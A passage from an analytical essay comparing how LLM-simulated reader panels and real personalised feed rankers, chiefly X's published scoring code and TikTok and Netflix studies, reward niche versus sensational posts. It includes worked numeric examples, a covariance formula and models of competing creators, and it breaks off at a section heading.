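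Even a slight lean can matter when every reader shares it. If each reader independently chooses the more alarming of two posts 55% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties, that post wins about 67% of contests with twenty readers and about 92% with two hundred. Adding readers reduces the effect of chance, so the shared bias decides more of the contests. The same arithmetic applies to human readers, but their lean would be a real preference among the public. If the lean comes from the model, the simulation overstates how well sensational posts perform, and because the simulated readers lack distinct tastes, niche posts have few loyal readers to offset that advantage.

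It is hard to tell how far the models' preferences overlap with the public's. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the chosen posts came from accounts with about 57,000 followers on average, against 6,300 for the others, although the models saw only the text. Perhaps the models recognise the kind of writing that attracts an audience, though a few huge accounts can distort such averages. The number of likes accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in what the models chose, compared with 4.4% for the topic. But likes depend heavily on follower count, so they aren't a clean measure of appeal either. Jung and An's headline test gives a clearer mismatch, since Qwen3-8B favoured questions that real readers clicked less.

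Negative posts also draw more responses where there is no human audience. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analysed 2.9 million Moltbook posts and found that negative ones got an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. Just over half of the replies to negative posts and comments were neutral in tone, so the agents were often responding to negativity without joining in. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, because a complaint about broken software is negative and also invites help. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that, on another network of AI agents, 80% of the accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20% got far more on the toxic ones.

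Language models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up a preference for bad news from people. A panel could still exaggerate the public's lean towards alarm, and no published comparison seems to have measured by how much. Rerunning El and Zou's contests with GPT-4o-mini and no personas would at least show how many of the panel's choices the model would have made anyway.

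## How real rankers decide who sees a post

People have lasting tastes, but a post benefits from them only if it reaches the right people. X is the only major social network that has published parts of the code that makes this match, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The January 2026 release showed how the parts of X's "For You" feed fit together. In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders can run, and in August it published the weight it gives each kind of response.

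### Finding candidates

Suppose the post about page 14 of the inspection report comes from a bridge inspector with 300 followers. It can enter someone's feed by two main routes. X keeps recent posts in memory, so when one of the inspector's followers opens the feed, the post is already a candidate. For everyone else, a retrieval step searches posts from accounts they don't follow.

Retrieval uses two neural networks. One turns a user's features and history into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system then multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results to get their dot product. The posts with the highest dot products become the user's candidates.

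In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, the first for local news and the second for engineering. The engineer's vector is (0.1, 0.9) and the page 14 post's is (0.2, 0.9), so their dot product is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83. The table compares two users with two posts.

| | Page 14 post (0.2, 0.9) | Death-trap post (0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (0.1, 0.9) | 0.83 | 0.36 |
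| Nurse (0.8, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The page 14 post is the better match for the engineer and the death-trap post for the nurse. X's small model uses 256 numbers instead of two, and training produces them without anyone deciding what each should mean.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the two routes and a few smaller ones bring in a few thousand candidates from a pool of millions. A post that everyone finds mildly interesting may be among the best few thousand for almost nobody, in which case it hardly spreads beyond its author's followers. The choose-one vote has a similar effect but is much stricter, because it has one place instead of a few thousand. None of this holds back a sensational post that many people respond to strongly.

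### Adding up the predictions

X first removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words the user has muted. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then reads the user's history and predicts how likely that user is to take each of many possible actions on each remaining post. The January code listed 15 actions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale counted 22 with weights in the May code, and the August model makes about sixty predictions. X combines them in a weighted sum:

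$$\text{score}(u, p) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, p)$$

Here P is the predicted probability that user u takes action a on post p, and w is the weight of that action. With one exception for people who follow each other, the weights don't depend on the user, so nearly all the personalisation at this stage comes from the probabilities.

A Russian news report on the August release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), lists X's main weights. The next table uses four of them, with invented probabilities, to score the page 14 post for two users.

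| Action | Weight | Engineer's probability | Adds | Nurse's probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 1% | −0.432 |
| Total | | | 0.31 | | −0.42 |

When a post's total is negative, X maps it to a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a positive score. The nurse will therefore almost certainly never see the post, but the nurse's indifference doesn't lower the post's score for the engineer. On El and Zou's panel, that indifference would have counted as a vote for the other post.

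The transformer also scores each post independently of the other candidates. Posts compete only when X sorts the scores, and the competition includes everything else the user might see, which may be holiday photos and football. In El and Zou's contests, a post has to beat a rival about the same story.

### What blocking and reporting do

Blocking an author has a weight of −31.2, muting one −58.8 and reporting a post −234. The report weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. X also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be large to have any effect.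 On those figures, the risk of a report typically takes away less than half of what the chance of a like adds.

These actions matter especially for sensational posts. A given chance of a reply, whether angry or friendly, counts ten times as much as the same chance of a like, which should help the death-trap post. But the post may also lead some people to tap "not interested" or mute its author, and a 1% chance that a user taps "not interested" cancels out an 8.6% chance of a reply. Whether real feeds favour divisive posts is therefore an empirical question. El and Zou's readers could not penalise a post in these ways.

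The score's basic form predates the current system. Twitter's 2023 formula also multiplied predicted probabilities by weights and weighted negative feedback heavily, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*.

### Followers, strangers and variety

X adjusts the scores before it builds the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a score a third higher than a followed account's to reach the same position. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts. When two people follow each other, the weight on replying to each other's original posts rises from 5 to 20. A post predicted to start a conversation between mutual followers can therefore rank above one that would get a better response from strangers.

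Strangers' posts must also pass 26 safety checks that X doesn't apply when the user follows the author. Some of these checks use spam filters that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also catch some innocent posts. So even if the inspector's post breaks no rule, it could reach all 300 followers and no one else.

Two further rules keep the feed varied. Under the first, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones less, down to a minimum of 25%. The other reorders roughly the top 150 posts to avoid choosing many similar ones. X then selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the rest as spares in case a final check removes some. Even if a hundred posts about bridges are good matches for the engineer, the feed may still be mostly about other things.

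Follow links help a niche post if its audience already follows the author. But if most of the fifty thousand people who care about cracked steel don't follow the inspector, the discount and the extra checks make them harder to reach.

Facebook also relies on connections users have chosen. For one part of its feed, it gathers posts from friends, Pages and Groups, then uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. A Group for bridge engineers would bring the page 14 post to suitable readers even if the predictions were poor.

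### What X hasn't published

The word "weights" has two meanings here. The scoring weights are the numbers in the table above, such as 5 for a reply. X withheld them in January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out, and released them on 13 August. The model weights are the numbers that the transformer learned in training and uses to calculate the probabilities. X has published the production model's design and training code, but apparently not its weights. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists them among the omissions, along with the indexes that retrieval searches.

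An outsider can therefore check how X turns a 2% chance of a reply into part of a score, but not whether X would predict 2% for a particular nurse and post. The small model from May can make predictions, but it has only two layers, and its predictions may differ a good deal from the real model's. X also keeps private the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X says publishing these systems would help people evade them.

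The published numbers also go out of date quickly. Mick, who tracks each release with the help of Claude, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had changed to −55.72. The penalty is larger than in August, but it has fallen relative to a like, from about 86 times the weight to about 79.

Mick also found a rule that X had written but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per hundred likes or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity". If X turned the rule on, the reward for some sensational posts could change overnight even if readers' tastes stayed the same. A simulation that copies X's scoring rule therefore reflects the rule as it stood on a particular day.

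### How much of a feed is really matched

X's code shows how the matching works but not how well. The best outside measurements come from TikTok, because people in the European Union can request their own viewing records and give them to researchers.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, examined the first 1,000 videos in the records of 220 users for signs that TikTok had chosen each video because of something the user had done or seen before. A video counted as personalised if it met any of seven conditions. For example, its creator might have appeared among the previous 50 videos, or it might share a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. Videos that met none counted as exploration, meaning that TikTok was trying something new.

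Some videos share a hashtag by coincidence, so Vombatkere and colleagues also shuffled videos between users' feeds. In the shuffled feeds, 20% of videos still counted as personalised, while in the real feeds a little over half did. They concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of the videos. If 20% of the videos chosen without regard to a user's interests also count as personalised by coincidence, a measured share of 50% would correspond to a true share of about 38%.

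This is a rough measure. A welding video with no shared hashtag counts as exploration even if TikTok showed it to a welder on purpose. Exploration videos also needn't go to random people, since TikTok may predict who might like them. And the measurement covers only a thousand videos, which is about three days of viewing at the average of 332 a day among donors in a newer study, described below.

Personalisation also varied greatly between users. In the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds, 74% of videos counted as personalised, compared with 31% in the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14% of the videos they saw, and the second only 3%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that liking videos and following accounts are the main drivers of personalisation. But their conditions for counting a video as personalised use likes and follows, so the videos shown to someone who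 likes many videos will meet those conditions more often even if TikTok ignores likes.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, grouped 2.65 million videos from the histories of 100 TikTok users by their content rather than their hashtags. They used a model that processes pictures and sound to turn each video into a vector, then sorted the vectors into 100 clusters, such as videos of pets or people talking while they cook.

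On an average day, TikTok recommended videos to a user from about 52 of the 100 clusters, but the user spent about half of their viewing time on five. About four of those five were different the next day, and over six months a user's top five clusters took up only 21% or 22% of their time. This variety is compatible with good matching, because a category such as "Videos featuring pets" is very broad. A good ranker could choose one pet video for a beekeeper and another for someone who has just bought a parrot.

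The same study casts some doubt on whether likes drive recommendations, at least in the short run. After a user liked a video, the next 10, 50 or 100 recommendations were slightly less similar to it than the ones before. TikTok might respond to likes over weeks, which this test wouldn't detect, or people might tend to like a video at the end of a run of similar ones.

Masood and colleagues also found that the average number of likes on recommended videos fell by about 617 a day. They believe that TikTok moves people towards less popular, more specialised videos as it learns their tastes. The decline would be good evidence that matching helps niche content, but they seem to have collected the like counts after users had watched the videos, so the latest videos had had less time to gather likes. This could explain part of the decline, though probably not all of it if most videos get most of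 their likes early.

Neither study shows what share of a post's showings goes to well-matched users, because both examined feeds rather than posts. Still, much of what people see seems to be only loosely matched to them. The reactions to a TikTok post therefore probably come from a mix of well-matched users and users to whom the ranker showed the post as a test.

### Trial audiences

A new post has no record of responses, so a ranker has little evidence of who likes it until some people have seen it. On X, the inspector's followers may see it first. X also has a special rule for small accounts. In the August code, the rule covered posts that were less than 24 hours old, had fewer than 1,000 showings, and came from authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. X could lift one such post to around 15th or 16th place in a user's feed, even if its score was too low to put it there. According to Mick,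 by December X had raised the follower limit to 50,000 and was giving each post a trial only among people who read its language, ending after two hours or 200 views.

Such a trial can bring back the bias of a generic audience. Suppose X showed the page 14 post to 200 people at random. If one user in a thousand cares about its subject, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 does. If 2% of people would like the death-trap post, the same trial would give it four likes on average. A ranker that gave more exposure to the posts that did best would show the death-trap post to more people and drop the page 14 post, so the fifty thousand people who would have loved the page 14 post would never see it.

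The result changes if the trial audience is even moderately well matched. If one viewer in ten cares about cracked steel and half of those like the post, it gets ten likes and wins easily. Whether a niche post spreads may depend mostly on who its first few hundred viewers are.

X seems to do better than a random trial, because the trial post has to come from the user's own candidates, and retrieval may already have selected some of them to suit that user. Antipov also cites comments in the code saying that a person's reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. A nurse's lack of interest should therefore do little to keep the post from engineers.

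Some parts of the system do seem to pool reactions, though. The August code contains an optional mode, off by default, that picks the trial post partly by its estimated rate of likes, with some randomness so that posts with few showings still get a chance. If that rate covers everyone who has seen the post so far, this step works like a small generic audience inside a personalised feed. Mick reports that early likes influenced which posts got a trial in December. A post's first like and its 32nd also each opened another route by which strangers could find it. Popularity can therefore still affect exposure, even though the weighted sum itself doesn't use a post's number of likes.

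Limits on a post's age also hurt niche posts more than posts that everyone can enjoy, which find new readers wherever the ranker sends them. Antipov reports that X drops posts older than 48 hours, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the limit varies with how a post enters the feed. Either way, a post for one user in a thousand has only a day or two to reach readers who may be scattered across the platform.

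The author's followers can make up for much of this. If most of the inspector's 300 followers are engineers, the page 14 post starts with a well-matched audience, and their reactions may help X find more people like them. El and Zou's model writes about every story in the day's news, so it would probably attract a more mixed following, and most of the first people to see its post about page 14 wouldn't care about welds.

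## When the two ways of scoring disagree: a worked example

The scoring rule alone can determine whether the page 14 post or the death-trap post scores higher. This example is original and uses made-up numbers, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

### Two posts and a thousand users

In this example, a platform has 1,000 users in ten communities of 100, and one of the communities consists of engineers. Anyone who sees the death-trap post has a 6% chance of engaging with it. For the page 14 post, the chance is 30% for engineers and 1% for everyone else.

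A rate of 6% is realistic for clicks, since half of all channels and videos have a click-through rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. It is high for likes and replies, but dividing every percentage in the example by ten would not change any of the rankings.

Suppose first that everyone sees both posts. The death-trap post gets 60 engagements. The page 14 post gets 30 from the engineers and 9 from the other 900 users, for a total of 39. If a panel measured these users perfectly, its average would be 6% for the death-trap post and 3.9% for the page 14 post.

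A majority vote is harsher on the page 14 post. A representative panel of twenty has two engineers, so if each member votes for the post they are more likely to engage with, the death-trap post wins 18–2. El and Zou's rule then drops the page 14 post from the training data. Real votes would be noisier, but that might not help it much. If readers chose each post in proportion to their chance of engaging with it, the expected result would be about 16–4.

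A single "typical reader" rates the appeal of the page 14 post even lower, at 1%, because that reader belongs to one of the other nine communities.

The page 14 post would have to engage more than 51% of the engineers to win on the panel average. It could not win the majority vote even if it engaged all of them, because they have only two votes.

### One slot for each user

Now suppose each user's feed has room for one post, and a perfect ranker picks the post that user is more likely to engage with. The 100 engineers see the page 14 post, and the other 900 users see the death-trap post. The table compares the results with those of the generic audiences.

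| Scoring rule | Death-trap post | Page 14 post |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reader | 6% | 1% |
| Panel average | 6% | 3.9% |
| Majority vote, panel of 20 | 18 votes | 2 votes |
| Matching, engagement rate | 6% (54 of 900) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| Matching, total engagement | 54 | 30 |

The page 14 post wins on engagement rate and loses on total engagement.

If the reward is the rate, the panel average is exactly right for the death-trap post but far too low for the page 14 post. A generic audience then understates the reward for niche content without overstating it for sensational content.

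If the reward is total engagements, a simulation that used a panel average would slightly overrate the niche page 14 post. The panel average gives it 65% of the death-trap post's score, but under matching it earns only 56% as many engagements. This is because the ranker gives the death-trap post nine times as many slots, and the page 14 post loses the few engagements it would have had from outsiders. A majority vote would still underrate the page 14 post.

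The platform gains from matching in either case. It gets 84 engagements with matching and 60 if it shows everyone the death-trap post, so replacing the ranker with a single popular choice would reduce engagement by 29%. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated the equivalent loss for Netflix at 12%, using a statistical model of what two million users watched. The example may therefore exaggerate the value of matching, although Netflix's loss may be smaller partly because users can search for films that the homepage doesn't show them.

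### Rate and total as rewards

YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives creators a similar example. A video is first shown 10,000 times, mostly to loyal fans, and 9% of those showings lead to a click. A week later it has been shown 100,000 times in total, and the rate has fallen to 3.5%. Clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500, although only 2.9% of the extra 90,000 showings led to one. YouTube tells creators to regard this as a success.

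According to the same page, a video on a very specialised topic can keep a high rate and still stop growing, because the platform eventually runs out of interested viewers. The page 14 post reaches that point once all 100 engineers have seen it.

Rewarding a model for its engagement rate would favour posts written for the most responsive group, however small. A post shown to ten people, four of whom responded, would score higher than both posts in the example. If the model were rewarded for total engagement, the size of the group would also matter.

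Exposure, the number of users matched with a creator's content, is a third possible reward. In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish between paying creators for exposure and paying them for how much the matched users engage, and note that platforms have widely used both. The death-trap post wins by 900 to 100 on exposure, a much bigger margin than its 54 to 30 on total engagement.

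### When more communities have their own post

So far, only the engineers have had a post that appeals to them more than the death-trap post. Suppose instead that k of the ten communities each have their own niche post, which appeals to them as much as the page 14 post appeals to engineers. The ranker then shows the death-trap post only to the other 10 − k communities, where it earns 6(10 − k) engagements.

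| Communities with their own post | Users shown the death-trap post | Its engagements | Engagements for each niche post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 54 | 30 |
| 5 | 500 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 100 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The death-trap post only ties with each niche post when there are five of them, and scores zero when there are ten, even though it is just as appealing.

Neither a panel average nor a series of two-post votes would reflect any of this. The death-trap post would still average 6% against 3.9% for each rival and beat each of them 18–2. Whether a generic audience overstates the reward for sensational content can therefore depend on what other posts the platform can show. A large platform probably has something for most communities, which would make the lower rows more realistic if the ranker can find those posts. The example also holds the supply of posts fixed, whereas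 real creators would respond to the rewards.

### The covariance formula

A short formula gives the gap between what a generic audience measures and the rate a post gets on a matched feed. Let $p_i$ be the probability that user i engages with the post when it appears in their feed, and let $x_i$ be their exposure, which is 1 if the platform shows them the post and 0 if it doesn't. A bar over a letter means the average over all users. The engagement rate is then

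$$\text{rate} = \frac{\sum_i x_i p_i}{\sum_i x_i} = \frac{\overline{xp}}{\bar{x}}$$

The covariance of exposure and engagement probability measures whether the users who see the post are also the ones likely to engage with it. Its definition is

$$\text{Cov}(x,p) = \overline{xp} - \bar{x}\,\bar{p}$$

Rearranging this for $\overline{xp}$ and substituting it into the first equation gives

$$\text{rate} = \bar{p} + \frac{\text{Cov}(x,p)}{\bar{x}}$$

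The engagement rate is the average engagement probability plus a second term, the covariance between exposure and engagement probability divided by average exposure. Even a perfect panel average would measure only the first term.

One user in ten sees the page 14 post, so its average exposure is 0.1. Its $\bar{p}$ is 0.039, and the average of $x_i p_i$ is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The covariance is therefore 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.039 = 0.0261, and the rate is 0.039 + 0.0261/0.1 = 0.30, as in the table. For the death-trap post, the covariance is zero because every user has the same 6% chance of engaging.

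That last assumption favours the panel, because matching can raise the engagement rate of a sensational post too. If the death-trap post engaged 10% of members in five communities and 2% in the other five, it would still average 6%, but a ranker that showed it only to the first five would get a rate of 10%.

Statisticians know the formula from a different problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used it to express how far the average among people who answer a survey differs from the average in the whole population. A pollster wants the covariance to be zero, while a ranker tries to make it as large as possible. Meng also split the gap into three factors:

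$$\text{rate} - \bar{p} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between exposure and engagement probability, f is the share of users who see the post, and σ is the standard deviation of the engagement probabilities. For the page 14 post, the ranker makes no mistakes, so ρ is 1. The middle factor is 3 and σ is 0.087, so the product of all three factors is 0.261.

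The middle factor grows quickly as the audience shrinks. For a post shown to one user in a thousand, it is about 32, so even a weak correlation can matter. Meng estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting that support in a survey. That was enough to make a sample of 2.3 million people no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

### When the gap disappears

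The covariance is zero if every user sees the post, because exposure then doesn't vary. It is zero on average if the platform chooses viewers at random. It is also zero if all users have the same engagement probability, as they would on a panel with complete persona collapse.

Real platforms occasionally show people content at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, which replaced some of the recommended videos in people's feeds with videos drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The experiment made almost 1.2 million of these replacements over about two weeks, without telling the users. The response rate for a video's random showings estimates its average appeal, while the rate for its ordinary showings also includes the effect of matching. The difference between the two rates estimates the covariance term for that video.

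*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) shows how large such a gap can be. For the study, 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service each rated ten randomly chosen songs. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for the songs the same users had chosen to rate. No ranker was solely responsible for that gap, since listeners decided which songs to rate and could also influence what their station played. But here too, people's tastes affected which reactions were counted.

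Zielnicki and colleagues' model gives a direct comparison for a modern ranker. They took the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to them and subtracted the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Only 6.8% of this difference came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The other 93% came from choosing users who were already more likely to watch the title or who responded more strongly to the recommendation, which corresponds to the covariance term. Their figures imply that the chosen users were roughly ten times as likely to watch a typical title as average users would have been with the same recommendation. In the example, the engineers are about eight times as likely as the average user to engage with the page 14 post.

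### When the ranker makes mistakes

A real ranker won't find all the engineers. If it shows the page 14 post to 100 people and only 50 of them are engineers, the post gets, on average, 15 engagements from the engineers and half an engagement from the others. Its rate falls from 30% to 15.5%, which is still well above the death-trap post's 6%. The two posts' rates would be about equal if 17 of the 100 viewers were engineers.

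A more cautious ranker might identify the same 50 engineers and show the death-trap post to everyone else. The page 14 post then keeps its 30% rate but earns only 15 engagements, while the death-trap post earns 57. The first ranker's mistakes, by contrast, lower the page 14 post's rate as well as its total.

Rankers tend to fall back on popular items when they lack data. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, build this tendency into a model and test its predictions in an experiment on about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, one group got every improvement to the recommendations as Netflix released it, while the other kept the old version. The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards the rest of the more popular half of the catalogue. The less popular half hardly gained because,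 Aridor and colleagues explain, such titles generate too little data for even a mature ranker to identify their audience reliably.

This limits what we can conclude from the example about small niches. A post that appeals strongly to a tenth of a platform's users is closer to Netflix's middle group than to its least popular titles. A post for one user in a thousand gives the ranker far fewer potential viewers to learn from, so it may never reach the high rate that perfect matching would bring.

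### A tailored post built on outrage

A third post, aimed at the same engineers, reads, "They overruled every engineer on that bridge, and now WE get the blame." If it engages 40% of them and 0.5% of everyone else, its average is 4.45%, so it loses to the death-trap post on a panel average. It also loses the majority vote 18–2.

The two generic rules disagree about whether the outrage post beats the page 14 post. Its panel average is higher, at 4.45% to 3.9%. But it loses a majority vote 18–2, because each reader must choose one post and the eighteen who aren't engineers are half a percentage point more likely to engage with the page 14 post. A model trained on such votes would learn to avoid this kind of tailored outrage.

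A matched feed gives the opposite result. The ranker fills all 100 engineers' slots with the outrage post, which gets 40 engagements, and the page 14 post gets none. The death-trap post keeps its other 900 viewers and the 54 engagements that come from them. All 94 engagements now go to sensational posts, compared with 60 when everyone saw only the death-trap post.

Matching can change the form of harmful content without removing it. If each of the ten communities had its own outrage post, the death-trap post would disappear from the feed, but the tailored posts would earn 400 engagements in total. A researcher who looked only for alarming posts aimed at the general public would wrongly conclude that matching had solved the problem.

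This result depends on the invented 40%. If the outrage post engaged only 25% of the engineers, the page 14 post would keep its place. The result also depends on there being only one slot. With two slots, the engineers would see both posts, but real feeds have far more candidates than slots, so posts would still compete.

### Picking one post from many

A simulation can show every post to every reader and still reward niche content much as a matched feed would. If all 1,000 users see both of the original posts and pick the one they are more likely to engage with, the death-trap post gets 900 votes and the page 14 post gets 100. These match the numbers of users who saw each post when the perfect ranker had one slot to fill.

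The same holds for any number of posts. For each user, the ranker selects the post they are most likely to engage with, and a reader in a choose-one vote picks that same post. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) counts users this way in its model of a personalised platform. The platform shows each user the single item with the highest predicted value for them, and a creator earns the number of users shown their item, minus the cost of making it.

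Ye and Steinhardt's simulation therefore has a generic audience, in that every reader sees every post, but it rewards a post with close to the exposure it would get from perfect matching. With only two posts, readers cast the same ballots as in a majority vote, but the losing post is still rewarded for the votes it gets.

However, a choose-one vote counts an engineer with a 30% chance of engaging the same as a nurse with a 6% chance. When five communities have niche posts, the death-trap post gets 500 votes and each niche post gets 100, even though each of the six posts would earn 30 engagements on a matched feed. The death-trap post stays ahead in the vote until nine communities have their own posts. So this rule still favours broad appeal more than total engagement on a matched feed does.

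Abstention could correct this if readers voted for their favourite post only when they would have engaged with it. The expected result with the original two posts would then be 54 votes to 30, which equals their total engagement under matching. Ye and Steinhardt let their readers abstain, so how close their rewards come to matched engagement depends on how often the readers do so. Realistic abstention would also make the scores very noisy, because at the example's rates a panel of 64 would cast only about five votes per round.

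The equivalence also requires the panel to have the same mix of tastes as the platform. A random panel of 64 would probably include about six of the example's engineers, but usually nobody interested in a post meant for one user in a thousand.

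## What competing creators produce when each user gets a different feed

The worked example left out how creators respond to rewards, which economists had already studied in broadcasting. In 1952, Peter Steiner asked which programmes competing radio stations would choose if each wanted as many listeners as possible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 listeners want only comedy, the other 100 want only opera, and stations with the same kind of programme share its audience equally. Two stations will both broadcast comedy, because each gets 450 listeners that way and would get only 100 with opera. Once nine stations broadcast comedy, a tenth does better with opera, which brings in 100 listeners instead of 90.

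In 1977, Jack Beebe extended the analysis to television viewers who will settle for a second choice. When there are few channels, a programme that most people will put up with can be more profitable than one that a minority loves. With enough channels, a minority programme is worth making as soon as the revenue from its audience covers its cost.

A personalised feed in effect gives each user a separate channel. Whether every minority then gets its own content also depends on how hard it is to make one post that suits everybody.

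### The cost of pleasing everyone

Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out when competing creators specialise, meaning that they make different kinds of content for different users. As in X's retrieval step, each user and each item is a vector, and the item's value to the user is their dot product. None of the numbers in the vectors is negative. The direction of an item's vector p is its genre and the length, written ‖p‖, is its quality. As before, each user sees only the item with the highest value for them. The creator's profit is

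$$\text{profit} = \text{users won} - \|p\|^{\beta}$$

The exponent β is at least 1 and sets how fast costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality doubles the cost if β is 1 and multiplies it by 16 if β is 4.

The same exponent determines how much it costs to appeal to two groups with one post. Suppose engineers care only about technical detail and commuters only about delays, so they have perpendicular vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A post worth 1 to the engineers and nothing to the commuters has length 1 and costs 1. A post worth 1 to both groups is (1, 1), which has length √2 and costs $2^{\beta/2}$. When β is 2, this equals 2, the cost of two separate posts, and when β is greater than 2, the combined post costs more.

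At smaller angles, a post for one group also has some value to the other. For two groups of equal size at an angle θ, creators begin to specialise when β exceeds

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

The formula follows from asking whether a creator gains by turning slightly away from the middle. If all the rivals write for the middle, a post's chance of winning a user is proportional to its value to that user raised to the power β. A creator who turns by a small angle δ towards one group gains some of its users and loses some of the other's. Compared with a total of 2 for staying in the middle, the creator gets

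$$\frac{\cos^{\beta}(\theta/2-\delta)+\cos^{\beta}(\theta/2+\delta)}{\cos^{\beta}(\theta/2)} \approx 2+\beta\delta^2\left[(\beta-1)\tan^2(\theta/2)-1\right]$$

Turning pays when the square bracket is positive, which happens when β is greater than $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$. This is the same number as β*.

| Angle between the groups | Threshold β* | Effect of doubling quality on cost, at the threshold |
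|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2 | 4 times |
| 60° | 4 | 16 times |
| 30° | about 15 | about 31,000 times |
| 0° | none | creators never specialise |

Groups with fairly similar tastes therefore get separate content only if quality becomes expensive extraordinarily fast.

The last row is the generic-audience case, where users are identical and every creator makes the same kind of content, whatever β is. Averaging over a panel has the same effect even if its readers differ, because the average of their dot products with a post equals the post's dot product with their average vector. The writer is effectively writing for a single reader. Persona collapse has a similar effect because it makes the angles between readers small.

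### A minority can gain without specialists

Below the threshold, creators competing on a matched feed all make the same kind of content. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this content maximises the product of its values to all users, so a post worth nothing to one group does very badly. A panel average rewards a different kind of content.

Suppose there are 90 commuters and 10 engineers, again at a right angle, and β is below 2. The table gives the value of a post of length 1 to each group.

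| What creators aim for | Value to a commuter | Value to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The highest panel average | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Winning users on a matched feed | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Matching nearly triples the post's value to the engineers and lowers its value to the commuters by about 5%. A little technical detail adds almost nothing to a panel's average, but on a matched feed it can win ten users whom rivals have neglected, whatever the commuters prefer. A generic audience can therefore understate the reward for appealing to a minority, even where no creator would write for that minority alone.

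Above the threshold, the number of creators affects how far they specialise, though it doesn't affect the threshold. With two creators and two groups at a right angle, each creator chooses at random how to mix content for the two groups, and an even compromise is the most likely choice. As more creators enter, their posts move towards serving one group or the other. This is close to Steiner's result for radio.

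Specialising also weakens competition. With two creators, each earns an average profit of 1 − 2/β, or half the value of a user when β is 4. If everyone makes the same kind of content, competition drives profit to zero. A niche post can therefore be profitable without being especially good. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that more accurate recommendations please users at first but reduce creators' motivation to produce content.

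Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold from the film ratings of 943 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site. The estimate generally fell as they used more numbers to describe each user, so a ranker that draws finer distinctions between users should encourage specialisation.

However, the model assumes that the ranker predicts every user's taste perfectly and that each creator makes only one item. It also has no harmful attribute, since a longer vector is at least as good for everyone. The death-trap post could therefore appear only as a high-quality compromise. The model supports the claim that generic audiences understate the reward for niche content, but it can't show whether they overstate the reward for outrage.

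Content with broad appeal may also be the most useful content available. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) models producers who divide limited space between facts that everyone values, such as a food's safety, and details that matter only to some readers. In this model, once AI summaries are good enough to draw away a producer's worst-matched readers, the producer gives less space to the shared facts. A ranker that keeps poorly matched readers away might have a similar effect, although Liu and Zhu didn't model one. The page 14 post could then become more technical and stop mentioning when the bridge will reopen.

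### When the ranker is imprecise

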